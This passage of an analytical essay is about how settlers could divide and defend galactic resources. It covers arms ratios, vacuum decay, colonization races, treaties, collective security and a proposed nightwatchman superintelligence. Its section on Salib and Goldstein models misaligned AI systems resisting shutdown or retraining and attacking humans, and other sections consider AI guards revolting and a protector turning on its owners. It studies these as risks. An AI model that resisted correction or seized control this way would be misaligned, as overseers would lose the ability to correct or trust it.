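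Greater distance can even help an attacker deliver more missiles at once. Missiles at 0.9 times the speed of light take about 250,000 years longer to come from Andromeda than missiles at 0.99 times the speed of light. An attacker could launch the slow ones first and the fast ones last, so that missiles built over 250,000 years arrived together. From the nearest star, the same method would combine only about five months of production. The defender would have a long time to see the slow missiles coming, but it would need enough stations to meet the slow and fast missiles in one battle.

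A defender can also be as rich as its rival and still be unprepared. Wiblin stresses that humanity is extremely vulnerable today because everyone lives on one planet whose orbit is easy to predict. A civilization with collectors around its first few stars wouldn't be much safer. He takes some comfort that nobody has destroyed Earth in the past billion years, which suggests that no hostile civilization with these abilities is nearby. But this isn't evidence about rivals who start from Earth, who are the ones a division of space has to deal with.

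### When expansion ends the danger

The expansion of the universe will eventually separate most rivals permanently. In the standard model of cosmology, distances between galaxies that aren't bound by gravity will come to double about every 12 billion years. But the farthest distance light can ever cross stays at roughly 17 billion light-years, so nothing sent from a galaxy after it passes that limit can reach us.

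| Distance today | Roughly when contact ends |
|---|---|
| 1 billion light-years | In 50 billion years |
| 100 million light-years | In 90 billion years |
| 10 million light-years | In 130 billion years |

The deliverable fraction, *f*, then falls to zero, so the owner needs no defense against that rival however rich it becomes. A rival spread across many galaxies weakens before contact ends completely, because its more distant galaxies drop out of range first. A galaxy's missiles stop being able to reach the owner before its light does.

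Gravity holds the Milky Way and Andromeda together, so the expansion of the universe will never separate them. The same is true of neighbors within any galaxy. A recipient whose rivals all live in other groups of galaxies needs protection for a limited time, while one that shares a group with a rival needs it for as long as both exist.

The time is limited, but a 99 percent chance of surviving 130 billion years still requires an average yearly risk of no more than about 1 in 13 trillion. These dates depend on the same uncertain cosmological model as Ord's limits.

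### Cheap safety makes early claims matter more

If a prepared defender is so hard to remove, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. Wiblin expects a stable patchwork of territories, with the long-term division of resources depending almost entirely on the settlement phase. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would make more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading another.

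This means that staying safe later takes few resources, but it also makes reaching a galaxy first more important. Suppose *k* is one in a thousand, and a proposal gives one party a galaxy that another party reaches first. The rightful owner would then need a thousand times as many resources as the squatter to take it back. Defenses would protect stolen claims as well as fair ones, so a party that expected this would have a strong reason to ignore the agreement and launch early.

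Arriving first isn't enough to hold a galaxy, because a new settlement has few defenses. Two parties that arrived at about the same time might fight a short war, and the winner could then be almost impossible to remove. Wiblin puts the settlement phase at a few million years, which is about right for the nearest galaxies, but ships would need billions of years to reach the most distant ones. Any rule about who gets which galaxy has to bind the ships before they leave, because a court on Earth would learn of a violation in Andromeda 2.5 million years after it happened.

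## Identify the threats that more resources cannot meet

Every threat so far has had a defense ratio, *k*, and a defender with enough resources could stop the attack even where *k* was high. Some dangers remain however many resources the defender has. One party's experiment might destroy everyone else, a rival might value an arms race for its own sake, or an owner's guards might turn on the owner.

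A party that fears these dangers will want power over others, such as a veto over what they do, a right to inspect them, or the ability to stop them. People often mistakenly ask for a larger share instead. The sign of this mistake is a proposal that cites one of these dangers to justify extra stars without explaining how the stars would reduce it.

### Acts that could destroy everyone

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) argues that spreading across many stars could make a civilization less safe. Spreading out would protect people from local disasters, such as asteroid impacts and exploding stars. But if any one settlement could destroy all the others, each new settlement adds to the chance that somebody will do it, by accident or on purpose. Stone thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end terrible suffering across a galaxy.

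Suppose each of *n* independent parties has a chance *q* of causing such a catastrophe in a given year. The total yearly risk is then about *n* × *q*. As calculated earlier, a 99 percent chance of surviving a million years requires a total yearly risk below 1 in 100 million, so ten billion parties would each have to keep their yearly risk below 1 in 10¹⁸.

The size of each party's holdings doesn't appear in this formula. A party with a million galaxies adds no more danger than a party with one star, provided both could cause the catastrophe. Taking over other parties would reduce *n*, but a party that absorbed 90 percent of them would cut the risk only tenfold, and only if it could control what happened everywhere it owned. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a very large holding might contain many settlements that act independently.

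Stone concludes that a catastrophe is practically certain in the long run. This conclusion is too strong, because it assumes the yearly risk never falls toward zero. The parties might also have similar values, or run on similar AI systems, and all refuse to do anything so destructive. But similar systems could make the same mistake.

More resources would help against one of the dangers Stone lists, self-replicating machines that hunt down civilizations, because defenders can shoot at them. The argument here depends on a danger that nobody can defend against, and Stone's main example is vacuum decay.

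#### How speculative is vacuum decay?

In physics, the vacuum is the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill space. The state we live in might be only "metastable", like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. If one small region reached a lower-energy state, a bubble of the new vacuum would spread at nearly the speed of light and change the laws of physics inside it. We would have almost no warning, and the bubble would destroy the matter in any shield we built.

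Under the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles, our vacuum appears to be metastable, meaning that it could decay but would last far longer than the present age of the universe if left alone. Whether it is metastable or completely stable depends on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the vacuum is completely stable if that mass is below about 171.5 GeV, a unit of particle mass. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives a measured value of 172.4 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.7 GeV, and says that physicists can't yet rule out a stable vacuum. Undiscovered particles could also affect whether the vacuum is stable.

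Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, identified 105 experts and got answers from 20. On average, they thought there was a 45.6 percent chance that the vacuum is metastable, but seven of them said 10 percent or less and seven said at least 70 percent. When asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger the decay of a metastable vacuum, eleven said there was no chance, while five put the chance at 90 percent or more. The paper reports an average of 18.8 percent, but the individual answers it describes can't average less than 25.5 percent. Neither figure represents a typical answer, because almost everyone was close to one extreme or the other.

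Some of those who answered zero argued that the hot early universe, or some violent natural event since then, would already have triggered the decay if anything could. Those who gave high answers argued that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow, perhaps with artificial black holes or a particle accelerator the size of the Sun. The first argument is good evidence that ordinary high-energy events are safe, but weaker evidence that a device designed to put the fields into a state that never arises naturally would be safe.

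Respondents who thought decay was possible generally expected it to be very difficult to trigger, even with the resources of a galaxy. If so, only the largest holders could do it, and *n* would be small. Giving everyone a larger share would then make everyone less safe, because more parties would have enough resources to try.

#### What a fearful party would demand

Stone lists six requirements for a system of government that could prevent such acts. It would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, know every way to cause a catastrophe, watch for all of them, and have the power to stop anyone who tried. It would also have to be impossible to overthrow or evade, and be able to deal with any alien civilizations it met. Stone admits this comes close to describing God, and proposes a ban on interstellar travel until someone solves the problem.

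Every party could have the right to inspect the others, because letting others inspect you doesn't stop you from inspecting them. Every party could also have a veto over a short list of experiments. But they couldn't all have the power to enforce the ban alone, since each would need to be able to overpower the rest. A veto over anything that might be dangerous would be too broad, because one party could use it to stop all the others from settling space.

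The best reply to Stone is that most parties would lose almost nothing under a narrow ban. Vacuum decay doesn't give anyone more resources, so even a greedy party has no reason to cause it. The exceptions are parties that want destruction or a deterrent. Korhonen's estimate implied that a small holder needs more weapons to deter a larger rival, but a device that could destroy everything would deter a rival of any size. The parties with the smallest shares might therefore be the least willing to give it up, unless they had another way to be safe.

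Distance could also help. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggests that probes moving apart at nearly twice the speed of light would remove the risk of total extinction. This would depend on the expansion of space, because without it the bubble would eventually catch any ship moving slower than light. With expansion, galaxies can't reach each other if they are farther apart today than Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light-years. Settlers who left Earth in opposite directions could reach galaxies that far apart, though the journey would take billions of years. A small share of resources far from other settlers would therefore protect better against vacuum decay than a large share near them.

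### Races that people want to stop

A veto is less useful against a rival that wants to keep competing. In the talk discussed earlier, Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of harmful competition. In the first, which includes most arms races, all sides would be better off if they slowed down together, so everyone has a reason to look for an agreement, though they may find it hard to trust one another. In the second, one side's values give it an advantage, and it may not want the competition to end.

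Carlsmith's example of the first kind comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which models settlers who launch "seeds", ships that travel to other stars and start new colonies. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first seed to arrive keeps it.

Suppose two seeds from each colony succeed on average. A colony could then send slightly faster seeds and accept fewer successes, and its descendants would still grow in number while pulling ahead. Those descendants could do the same until only one seed per colony succeeded on average. The leading colonies would then be using everything they could spare to stay in front.

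If only one ordinary seed ship in a trillion survived a journey, tougher ships that could travel twice as far at the same risk would survive it one time in a million. Colonists at the front would therefore also be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on each tougher ship.

Carlsmith describes this as a race that everyone would like to slow down, but in Hanson's model it can happen even if no one regrets it. Settlers who hold back fall behind, which leaves the front to those who keep going. An agreement to slow down therefore has to come early, while the people who want one still have influence. Hanson (2008) later says that our descendants' behavior will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

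Enforcing an agreement later would be hard. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a 1998 email, Hanson estimates that the resources needed to catch settlers who break a speed limit grow roughly exponentially with their lead. If each extra light-year of lead doubled the resources needed, a lead of 20 light-years would multiply them by about a million. Enforcers would have to travel with the first settlers, because a large reserve back home would soon be useless.

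The race might be less severe if ships made very long journeys. *Space races* points out that Hanson assumes short hops between stars, which give selection many generations to favor the fastest settlers. If ships flew directly to distant galaxies, there would be few generations, so the original builders' choices might matter more than selection.

### Rivals with locust values

Carlsmith uses the term "locust values" for value systems whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. To explain why they are a special problem, he uses AI researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that a party with good values can copy whatever its rivals do to gain resources and influence (Christiano, 2019).

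Suppose good parties hold 99 percent of all resources and a hostile AI holds 1 percent. The good parties could split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and each group could copy the AI's strategy. Together they would then expect to keep about 99 percent. This would help anyone dividing up space, because each recipient could expect to keep its relative share without starting with more than its rivals.

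The assumption is plausible if the rival wants resources in order to make something. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and a party that wants to fill it with happy people must both gather resources first, and they can use the same ships and weapons. Both would also prefer to avoid a race that used up the resources they were competing for.

A locust has no such reason for restraint. It might burn a whole galaxy's resources to travel 1 percent faster to the next one. On a ten-billion-light-year journey at close to the speed of light, it would arrive about 100 million years earlier. If the first settlers to arrive can hold what they reach, the locust would keep the galaxy it reached.

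Another party could copy this strategy and keep its share of the territory, but it would destroy most of what it wanted. If ten galaxies lay in a row and the only way to win each one was to burn the one before, the copying party would end up with one usable galaxy out of ten. A locust would be satisfied with the same result, because it wanted to burn the other nine.

For the same reason, an agreement can't end an arms race with a locust that enjoys building weapons. Two ordinary rivals can each gain by spending less on arms and more on other things, but this locust doesn't want to use the resources for anything else. In Richardson's terms, it has no "fatigue" to slow its buildup, so it would keep adding weapons whatever its rival did.

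#### How large is the locusts' advantage?

A patient party could copy the locusts at first and start using its resources for other purposes later. Carrying the instructions for this would hardly slow its ships. A ship slower by one part in a trillion would arrive about four days later after ten billion years of travel. The reachable universe is also finite, so the patient party could stop racing once no galaxies were left to claim.

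The speed of light also limits the advantage that extra resources give. If everyone's ships already travel at 99.9 percent of that speed, burning more resources can make them at most about 0.1 percent faster. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a ship that much faster could still arrive up to ten million years sooner after a journey of ten billion light-years.

Locusts might also bargain about territory, even if they won't agree to consume less. A war that used more resources than it gained would slow their growth, so a locust facing strong defenses might accept a border and consume unclaimed galaxies instead. But it would have less reason to respect the border once it had little else left to consume. The most dangerous time might be just before that point, while it still had enough resources to attack.

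The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) offers a broader reason to expect restraint. In *Against the Empire*, he argues that conquerors waste much of what they win. Taking an occupied star system requires far more resources than settling an empty one, and an arms race uses up resources that a civilization wanted for other purposes. He points to Spain and Portugal as empires that lost more than they gained, though he calls the wider historical record ambiguous. He expects advanced civilizations to stay compact and use their resources efficiently.

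A paperclip maker has a reason to avoid war, because a galaxy used for weapons can't be turned into paperclips. That reason is much weaker for a locust, which doesn't mind using up resources. Waste would still limit a locust, since energy lost in a failed invasion can't power its next ships. Ćirković argues that the urge to expand comes from biology and will fade once machines replace biological beings. But if machines copy themselves and their values vary, selection could again favor those that expand.

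#### Preventing locusts

A party that fears locusts would want to stop anyone from creating them, or at least stop them from growing powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require this kind of control, although he finds it frightening. Such control could include limits on settlement, population growth, technology and weapons. A government strong enough to enforce these limits could become a tyranny or prevent all progress.

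All parties could benefit from a ban on creating locusts, provided inspectors could recognize locust values. But the parties couldn't all have the right to decide who is a locust and attack first, because a frightened party that claims every star it can reach would look a lot like a locust. Two such parties could each conclude that the other had to be destroyed.

The best reply is that such rivals don't have to exist. A ban on building AIs that value only growth would deprive few people of anything they want, and it would be easiest to agree on before anyone left the Solar System. It would need continuing inspection, because parties that come to value power for its own sake may gain it faster than others. If defenders have the advantage in space, there is less reason to worry, but that advantage wouldn't stop such AIs from using up galaxies that nobody had claimed.

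### Guards that change sides

Even a party with no hostile neighbors may be in danger from its own defenses. An enemy could subvert its guards, whether human or AI, or their loyalties could change over time. A larger force can make this danger worse.

Suppose, as before, that a party with *d* units of defense has a 1/(1+*d*) chance of losing to an outside attack. Now suppose each unit also has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a successful revolt.

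| Units of defense | Risk from outside | Risk from the guards | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 0.01% | About 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.1% | About 0.2% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 1% | About 1% |

The party is safest with about 999 units. If it increases its defenses tenfold from there, it is about five times as likely to be destroyed. No amount of spending can bring the total risk much below 0.2 percent unless the guards become more trustworthy.

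Ćirković similarly thinks an expanding empire is somewhat more vulnerable to tyranny than a compact civilization, because its leaders can turn its huge military forces against its own citizens. This is a reason to keep forces small, but a small force may not stop an outside attack. Distance makes the choice harder, because an owner might not learn of a revolt on the far side of its territory for tens of thousands of years.

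Dividing control among guards helps more than adding guards. Suppose there are three guards, each with an independent 1 percent chance of betraying the owner. If any one of them could seize power alone, the owner's risk would be almost 3 percent. If seizing power took at least two of them, the risk would be only about 0.03 percent.

But AI guards may not be independent. If all three were copies of the same system, one flaw could turn them all against the owner at once, and the risk would remain 1 percent. Comparing the copies could reveal an accidental change in one, but not a mistake they had all shared from the start. The owner would do better with different designs from different builders. The same problem applies to any enforcer the parties set up together, including the proposed nightwatchman, a superintelligent enforcer carried by every settlement ship.

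A fearful party would want to be able to inspect its own guards and shut them down, and every party could have this ability at once. It might also want to be able to shut down its neighbors' guards, since subverted guards could attack it even if the neighbor who owned them was friendly. But two neighbors couldn't safely have this power over each other. Whoever used it first would leave the other defenseless, so each would have a reason to act first.

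Inspecting each other's guards would be safer than holding such a switch, but inspectors might find weaknesses that their own side could exploit in an attack. Requiring all three guards to agree before acting would prevent a single traitor from using the force against its owner, but it would also let an enemy paralyze the defense by subverting one guard.

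## Choose an arrangement that protects everyone at once

Recipients can't all be safe by outbuilding one another, so dividing space resources also requires an arrangement that protects them all. They could limit arms by treaty, promise to defend one another, rely on legal rights and trade, accept a single protector, or put an enforcer on every settlement ship.

| Arrangement | What the parties must verify | Who acts against a violator | How soon | How it fails |
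|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arms limits by ratio** | What weapons each party has | The other parties, by rearming | As fast as they can build | Someone cheats, leaves, or builds what the treaty doesn't cover |
| **Mutual defense** | Who attacked whom | The other members | When their forces arrive | Members stay out or come too late |
| **Rights and trade** | Whether each side kept its bargains | Courts, and partners who stop trading | After someone notices the breach | One side no longer needs the other |
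| **A single protector** | The protector's design and orders | The protector | Within hours or weeks in the Solar System | It turns on the people it protects, or someone captures it |
| **An enforcer on every ship** | The design of every copy | The copy on the spot | Before the act, if it works | The copies share a flaw, or someone rewrites their rules |

The usual mistake is to assume enforcement without saying who would arrive in time. A proposal makes this mistake when it lists everyone's rights in detail but doesn't say what force would uphold them, where that force would be, or how long it would take to get there.

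### Limits on arms by ratio

In February 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. No new ship of either type could exceed 35,000 tons, and the five countries agreed to build none for ten years, with a few exceptions. Britain, which had once insisted on matching the next two navies combined, accepted equality with the United States.

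The savings were large. The American opening proposal, which the final treaty mostly followed, would have scrapped 66 ships totaling almost 1.9 million tons, including ships still under construction. Japan's navy had been taking nearly a third of the government's budget. American naval spending roughly halved between 1921 and 1923, although some of that fall came from the end of wartime spending.

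A treaty like this can save money without making anyone less safe, because a relative need depends on the ratio between fleets rather than their size. A country that needs 60 percent of its rival's strength is as safe with 6 ships against 10 as with 60 against 100.

Agreeing on the ratio is the hard part. Japanese planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be one and a half times as strong as the defender's, which makes the defense ratio, *k*, about two-thirds. They therefore wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, and 60 percent looked too low. But the treaty also stopped the United States and Britain from building new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which helped to lower *f*, the fraction of its fleet that the United States could deliver to a fight near Japan. With *k* at two-thirds, 60 percent is enough as long as *f* is no more than 90 percent.

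American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams during the conference, so the American negotiators knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent. Because the treaty limited the size of each navy, countries now competed partly through negotiation instead of shipbuilding, and spying on the other side could gain them more than building another battleship.

#### How the treaty broke down

The treaty had no inspectors, but each country had to tell the others when it started a new battleship and how big it would be. Battleships were also hard to hide and took about three years to build. If one country cheated, the others' only remedy was to start building again, but they would usually have had time to do so.

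Competition moved to cruisers, because the Washington treaty limited their size and guns but not their number. Navies built many cruisers close to the 10,000-ton limit, and several Japanese and Italian ships secretly exceeded it. A second treaty in 1930 limited the number of cruisers as well, which angered many Japanese naval officers. At the end of 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It then built the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, and hid its size.

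A ratio would be harder to maintain during rapid growth in space. If a party's industry doubled every month and it hid a violation for six months, it could have 64 times the permitted force before anyone responded. News of a violation would take more than four years just to travel between neighboring stars. Growth would slow once a party used all the energy of its star, but the party could still convert civilian industry to military use. If the treaty let it use 1 percent of its energy for arms, it could increase its forces up to a hundredfold by breaking the treaty. The conversion might be quick, since a laser that pushes ships between stars could also serve as a weapon.

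Arms limits are therefore most useful in the Solar System, where inspectors can visit and the parties can restrict collectors and lasers as well as weapons. The limits fix the ratio at a level everyone accepts for now, but the relative need remains, so a party that comes to dislike its limit has a reason to leave.

### Mutual defense

Under collective security, all members commit to act against any member that attacks another. Each member can then count the others' forces as part of its own defense, so a small holder doesn't have to match a large one by itself.

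Such an arrangement works only if no member is too large for the rest to stop. Suppose one member holds a share *s* of all resources and attacks with everything it has, and the others need *k* times its resources to stop it. They hold 1−*s*, so they can stop it if 1−*s* is at least *k* × *s*. The largest safe share is therefore 1/(1+*k*), or less if some of the others' forces arrive too late.

| *k* | Largest safe share if all the others' forces arrive in time | If a tenth of them arrive in time |
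|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.4% |

The same limits apply to a group of members that attack together. Mutual defense therefore requires that any likely group of aggressors stay below a maximum size, rather than that every recipient reach a minimum size. All the recipients can meet that condition at once, which isn't true of the two-power standard, but they have to keep their promises to defend each other.

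#### The League of Nations and the United Nations

The League of Nations, founded in 1920, treated a member that went to war in breach of the League's rules as having attacked all the others. The other members had to cut off trade with it immediately. But in 1921 the members agreed that each would decide for itself whether anyone had broken the rules.

When Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, the League of Nations' council found within a week that it had broken the League's covenant. Economic sanctions began six weeks after the invasion but left out oil, which the Italian army needed most. Britain could have closed the Suez Canal to Italian troopships but didn't. Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany, and the United States, which wasn't a League member, could go on selling oil to Italy. Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League dropped its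 sanctions two months later.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 gave the Security Council the power to order military action, using forces that members would set aside by agreement. Members never made those agreements. Each of the five permanent members can veto any action, so the council can't act against one of them. In 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, it vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion.

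The council did authorize force when North Korea invaded South Korea in 1950, but only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. It did so again after Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, and the war to free Kuwait began five and a half months later. In both cases the United States supplied most of the outside forces.

Free-riding helps explain why mutual defense tends to depend on one very large member. Suppose stopping an aggressor takes 100 units of resources and is worth 300 units in total to a hundred members, or 3 to each. No member would spend 100 units to gain 3, so they all wait for somebody else to act. But if one member received 40 percent of the benefit, it would gain 120 units and be willing to act alone. The small members are then safe only while their interests match the large member's.

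#### Punishment that comes too late

Distance makes the problem worse. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that neighboring galaxies might take millions of years to learn of a conquest and prepare a response, and that each would rather strengthen its own defenses than spend resources punishing the conqueror. If the victim were in Andromeda, help from the Milky Way would arrive at least five million years after the attack.

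A patient conqueror would still have reason to fear a punishment that came after a long delay. If it hoped to keep the galaxy for 100 billion years and lost it after five million, it would lose 99.995 percent of the time it wanted. But the threat is weak because the conqueror would have time to prepare its defenses, and would then be as hard to remove as any other prepared defender. By then there might also be no victim left to rescue, and the punishers might have lost interest in a promise their ancestors made.

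Past empires give a rough idea of how much delay a government can tolerate. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the 19th century. In three months, a radio signal would travel far beyond Neptune but cover only about 6 percent of the distance to the nearest star. Nobody knows how fast cohesion falls as the delay grows. AI systems might do better than colonial governors, but even if they stayed loyal for millions of years, their forces would still arrive late.

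Mutual defense could work in the Solar System, provided no group grew too large. Between stars, help has to be there before the attack.

### Rights and trade between humans and AI systems

Arms limits and mutual defense rely on threats, which don't work against a party that already expects others to destroy it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) think advanced AI systems may soon be in this position. They consider "misaligned" systems, which pursue goals that people don't want. The company that made such a system owns it under present law and has a strong reason to shut it down or retrain it. Either would prevent the system from achieving its goals, so it has a strong reason to resist.

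Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs. Each side either attacks, trying to disable the other permanently, or ignores the other and pursues its own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs get 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs get 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 against an attacker, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful side. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

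The order of the numbers matters more than their exact values, and that order depends on assuming that attack has the advantage. If defense were so strong that attacking a peaceful side brought less than 3,000, neither side would gain by breaking the peace. The model therefore fits the crowded Solar System better than well-defended galaxies.

#### Why a promise not to attack isn't enough

A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't protect the two sides, because if one side broke it, the other would no longer exist to sue. Legal penalties don't help either, since an AI that already expects to be shut down has nothing more to lose.

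Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs a right not to be shut down or altered, while still letting their owners make them work. In their example, AIs that obey get 1,500 and the humans who exploit them get 3,500. The AIs would get only 1,000 by fighting, so the peace holds.

This peace is fragile. Suppose attacking a peaceful side brings 3,999 instead of 5,000. To keep the peace, the humans would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 for themselves, which is impossible with only 3,999 to share. The AIs also can't be sure the humans will keep their word, because every improvement for the AIs leaves the humans with less. If the humans expect AIs to become stronger, they also have a reason to attack while they can still win.

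#### How contracts change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. Humans might then trade an AI computing power for a cancer treatment. Each bargain would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides would gain from it. War would end all future bargains, so the longer the two sides expect to trade, the more they would lose by fighting. AIs that owned property would also have something to lose, so courts could punish them for fraud or violence.

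With their original numbers, peace is worth 3,000 to each side plus an extra *G* from future trade, while attacking a peaceful partner still brings 5,000. Peace is then the better choice once *G* is above 2,000. Forty years of trade worth 50 a year would only just reach that level.

Even with trade, fear can lead a side to attack. If it expects to be attacked, it gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. But peace can survive more suspicion when trade is more valuable. With *G* at 4,000, a side should stay peaceful only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is below two-thirds. With *G* at 10,000, that threshold rises to 89 percent.

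#### When trade stops protecting the weaker side

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power. Humans can control weaker systems anyway, and the most powerful systems might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. But Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep people useful for longer than many assume.

Suppose an hour of an AI's work produces either 1,000 units of research or 10 units of maintenance, and an hour of a person's work produces one unit of either. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 100 units of research for each unit of maintenance it produces. It therefore gains by trading a person anything less than 100 units of research for a unit of maintenance, and the person gains by receiving anything more than one. Both stop gaining from this trade if the AI can make a new worker that does the maintenance for less than a person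 needs to live on.

Comparative advantage explains why trading is better than leaving each other alone, but not why it is better than conquest. A conqueror that could take the small holder's stars with few losses, and do everything the small holder did with them, would have no need to trade. Trade protects the small holder only if war would bring the conqueror heavy losses or destroy something it couldn't replace, such as skills or the willing cooperation of the people who have them.

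The parties might also have little to trade. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry that two parties who value every extra star as much as the last, and don't care when they get it, can only gain at each other's expense. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) answers that the parties could still specialize. One might study propulsion while the other studied how to turn matter into computers, and both would gain from reaching galaxies sooner and using them better. This is a good answer while there are still useful things to discover, but it gives less reason to expect trade after each side has learned them all.

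Trade over great distances is also hard to police. Forethought imagines that Earl, on Earth, devotes some resources to what Andy values, and in return Andy, in Andromeda, runs computer copies of Earl. Earl can't easily tell what Andy's computers are running. If Andy cheats and Earl finds out two million years later, Andy will already have had two million years of benefits.

Legal rights give a party's rivals less reason to attack it, though they don't change how much defense it would need if attacked. Reducing the motive to attack may be better than reducing the need for defense, but someone still has to uphold the law. The online essay *On owning galaxies* doubts that today's property rights will survive the arrival of very powerful AI. Even if they do, the rich might use their wealth to change the law in their favor, as a commenter on another essay, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent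 inequality*, warns. A small holder that relies on legal rights therefore needs some control over the legislature as well as a good case in court.

### A single protector

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a common power over them live in a state of war, because each has reason to fear the rest. He proposed that everyone give up the use of force to a single sovereign. A neighbor's possessions would then matter much less, because the sovereign would be stronger than any neighbor.

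The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a protector like this could arise without anyone planning it. People would hire agencies to defend them, and the agencies would sometimes fight. Protection is a relative good, because an agency's clients lose when it fights a stronger one. Clients would therefore move to the strongest agency until it dominated its area. Nozick thought such a protector could be legitimate only as a "nightwatchman state", which protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else.

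The online proposal *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would give a similar job to an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people. The ASI would prevent invasions, large biological attacks and the building of rival superintelligences. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, for example, it would warn Russia that the attack would fail. If Russia went ahead, the ASI would destroy Russia's weapons without hurting anyone. It would also block early claims to space, on the ground that today's governments can't give away galaxies on behalf of future people or understand what they would be giving up.

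The major powers would agree on the watchman's duties, then observe its training closely enough to know that nobody had given it secret orders. They could change its duties or retire it only by consensus. If the United States and China couldn't trust a single system, each might build its own to watch the other. But the proposal doesn't settle what would happen if the two systems disagreed, for example over an invasion of Taiwan. If they were strong enough to fight each other, the security dilemma would return.

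#### Who is safe from the protector

Nobody could resist the protector, whatever they owned. John Locke, writing a few decades after Hobbes, compared accepting such a protector to guarding against polecats and foxes but thinking it safe to be eaten by lions. Every recipient would depend on the protector's design and on whoever could change its orders.

That might still be a good bargain. Suppose the recipients face a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of being destroyed by war, and the protector has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw that would appear soon after it started operating. Over a century, the two risks are about equal. Over 10,000 years, war would have about a 63 percent chance of destroying them, while the risk from the protector would still be 1 percent. But if the protector's goals had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of drifting in a way that turned it against them, it would be no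 safer than the wars it prevented.

A protector's record in its first century would therefore be weak evidence that it would be safe for a billion years. Before giving up their weapons, the recipients would need evidence that its risk falls over time.

A single protector could send signals anywhere in the Solar System within hours, and forces within weeks or months. It couldn't reach settlements around other stars that quickly.

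### A nightwatchman on every ship

Forethought proposes sending a protector with the settlers. It developed the idea from a line in a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The supplement suggests that every ship sent to settle another star could carry a nightwatchman superintelligence, which would stop the colony from seizing resources that belonged to others.

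Forethought agrees that distant settlers may be safe from conquest if defense has the advantage. But the same advantage would leave outsiders unable to stop a settlement that wasted resources in a race, created suffering on an enormous scale, or set off something like vacuum decay. Its proposal works as follows:

1. **Every ship carries a watchman.** Ships might have to wait until people have chosen the rules and understand the main dangers. Slow ships, or ships that couldn't build copies of themselves, might not need one. But sending watchmen later wouldn't work, because a rogue settlement might outrun or overpower them.
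2. **The watchman stays stronger than the colony.** It monitors large industry and any new superintelligence, so that nothing in the star system can defeat it.
3. **Ships that leave the colony carry copies.** The watchman stops any ship that doesn't have one, or that breaks rules against wasteful racing.
4. **It enforces a short code.** Settlers have to respect property, not destroy the universe, and not create astronomical amounts of suffering. Otherwise they govern themselves.
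5. **It can enforce contracts.** Earl and Andy could ask the watchman in Andromeda to check that Andy was keeping his promise. It might also collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone.
6. **Legitimate authorities can update it.** Everyone might vote for a new prohibition, or scientists might discover a new danger.
7. **It may eventually switch itself off.** This could happen once settlers have reached every available star and the galaxies have moved too far apart to affect one another.

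This is the only one of the five arrangements in which the enforcer is always nearby. The enforcer could stop a violation before it happened, so it wouldn't need to threaten a punishment that might never come. The arrangement would also make many neighbors' resources irrelevant to security, because a rich neighbor's own watchman would stop that neighbor from attacking.

The relative need would shift to the watchman, though, which would need resources of its own to stay stronger than a growing colony.

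#### One flaw in every copy

Forethought wants the watchmen to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, across every settlement and the whole future, is far below one. If each of the 10²¹ stars within reach had a watchman, each watchman's chance of ever failing would have to be below 1 in 10²³ to keep the expected number of failures below 0.01. Forethought accepts that nobody can build anything this reliable today, but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematical proofs about software will eventually make it possible.

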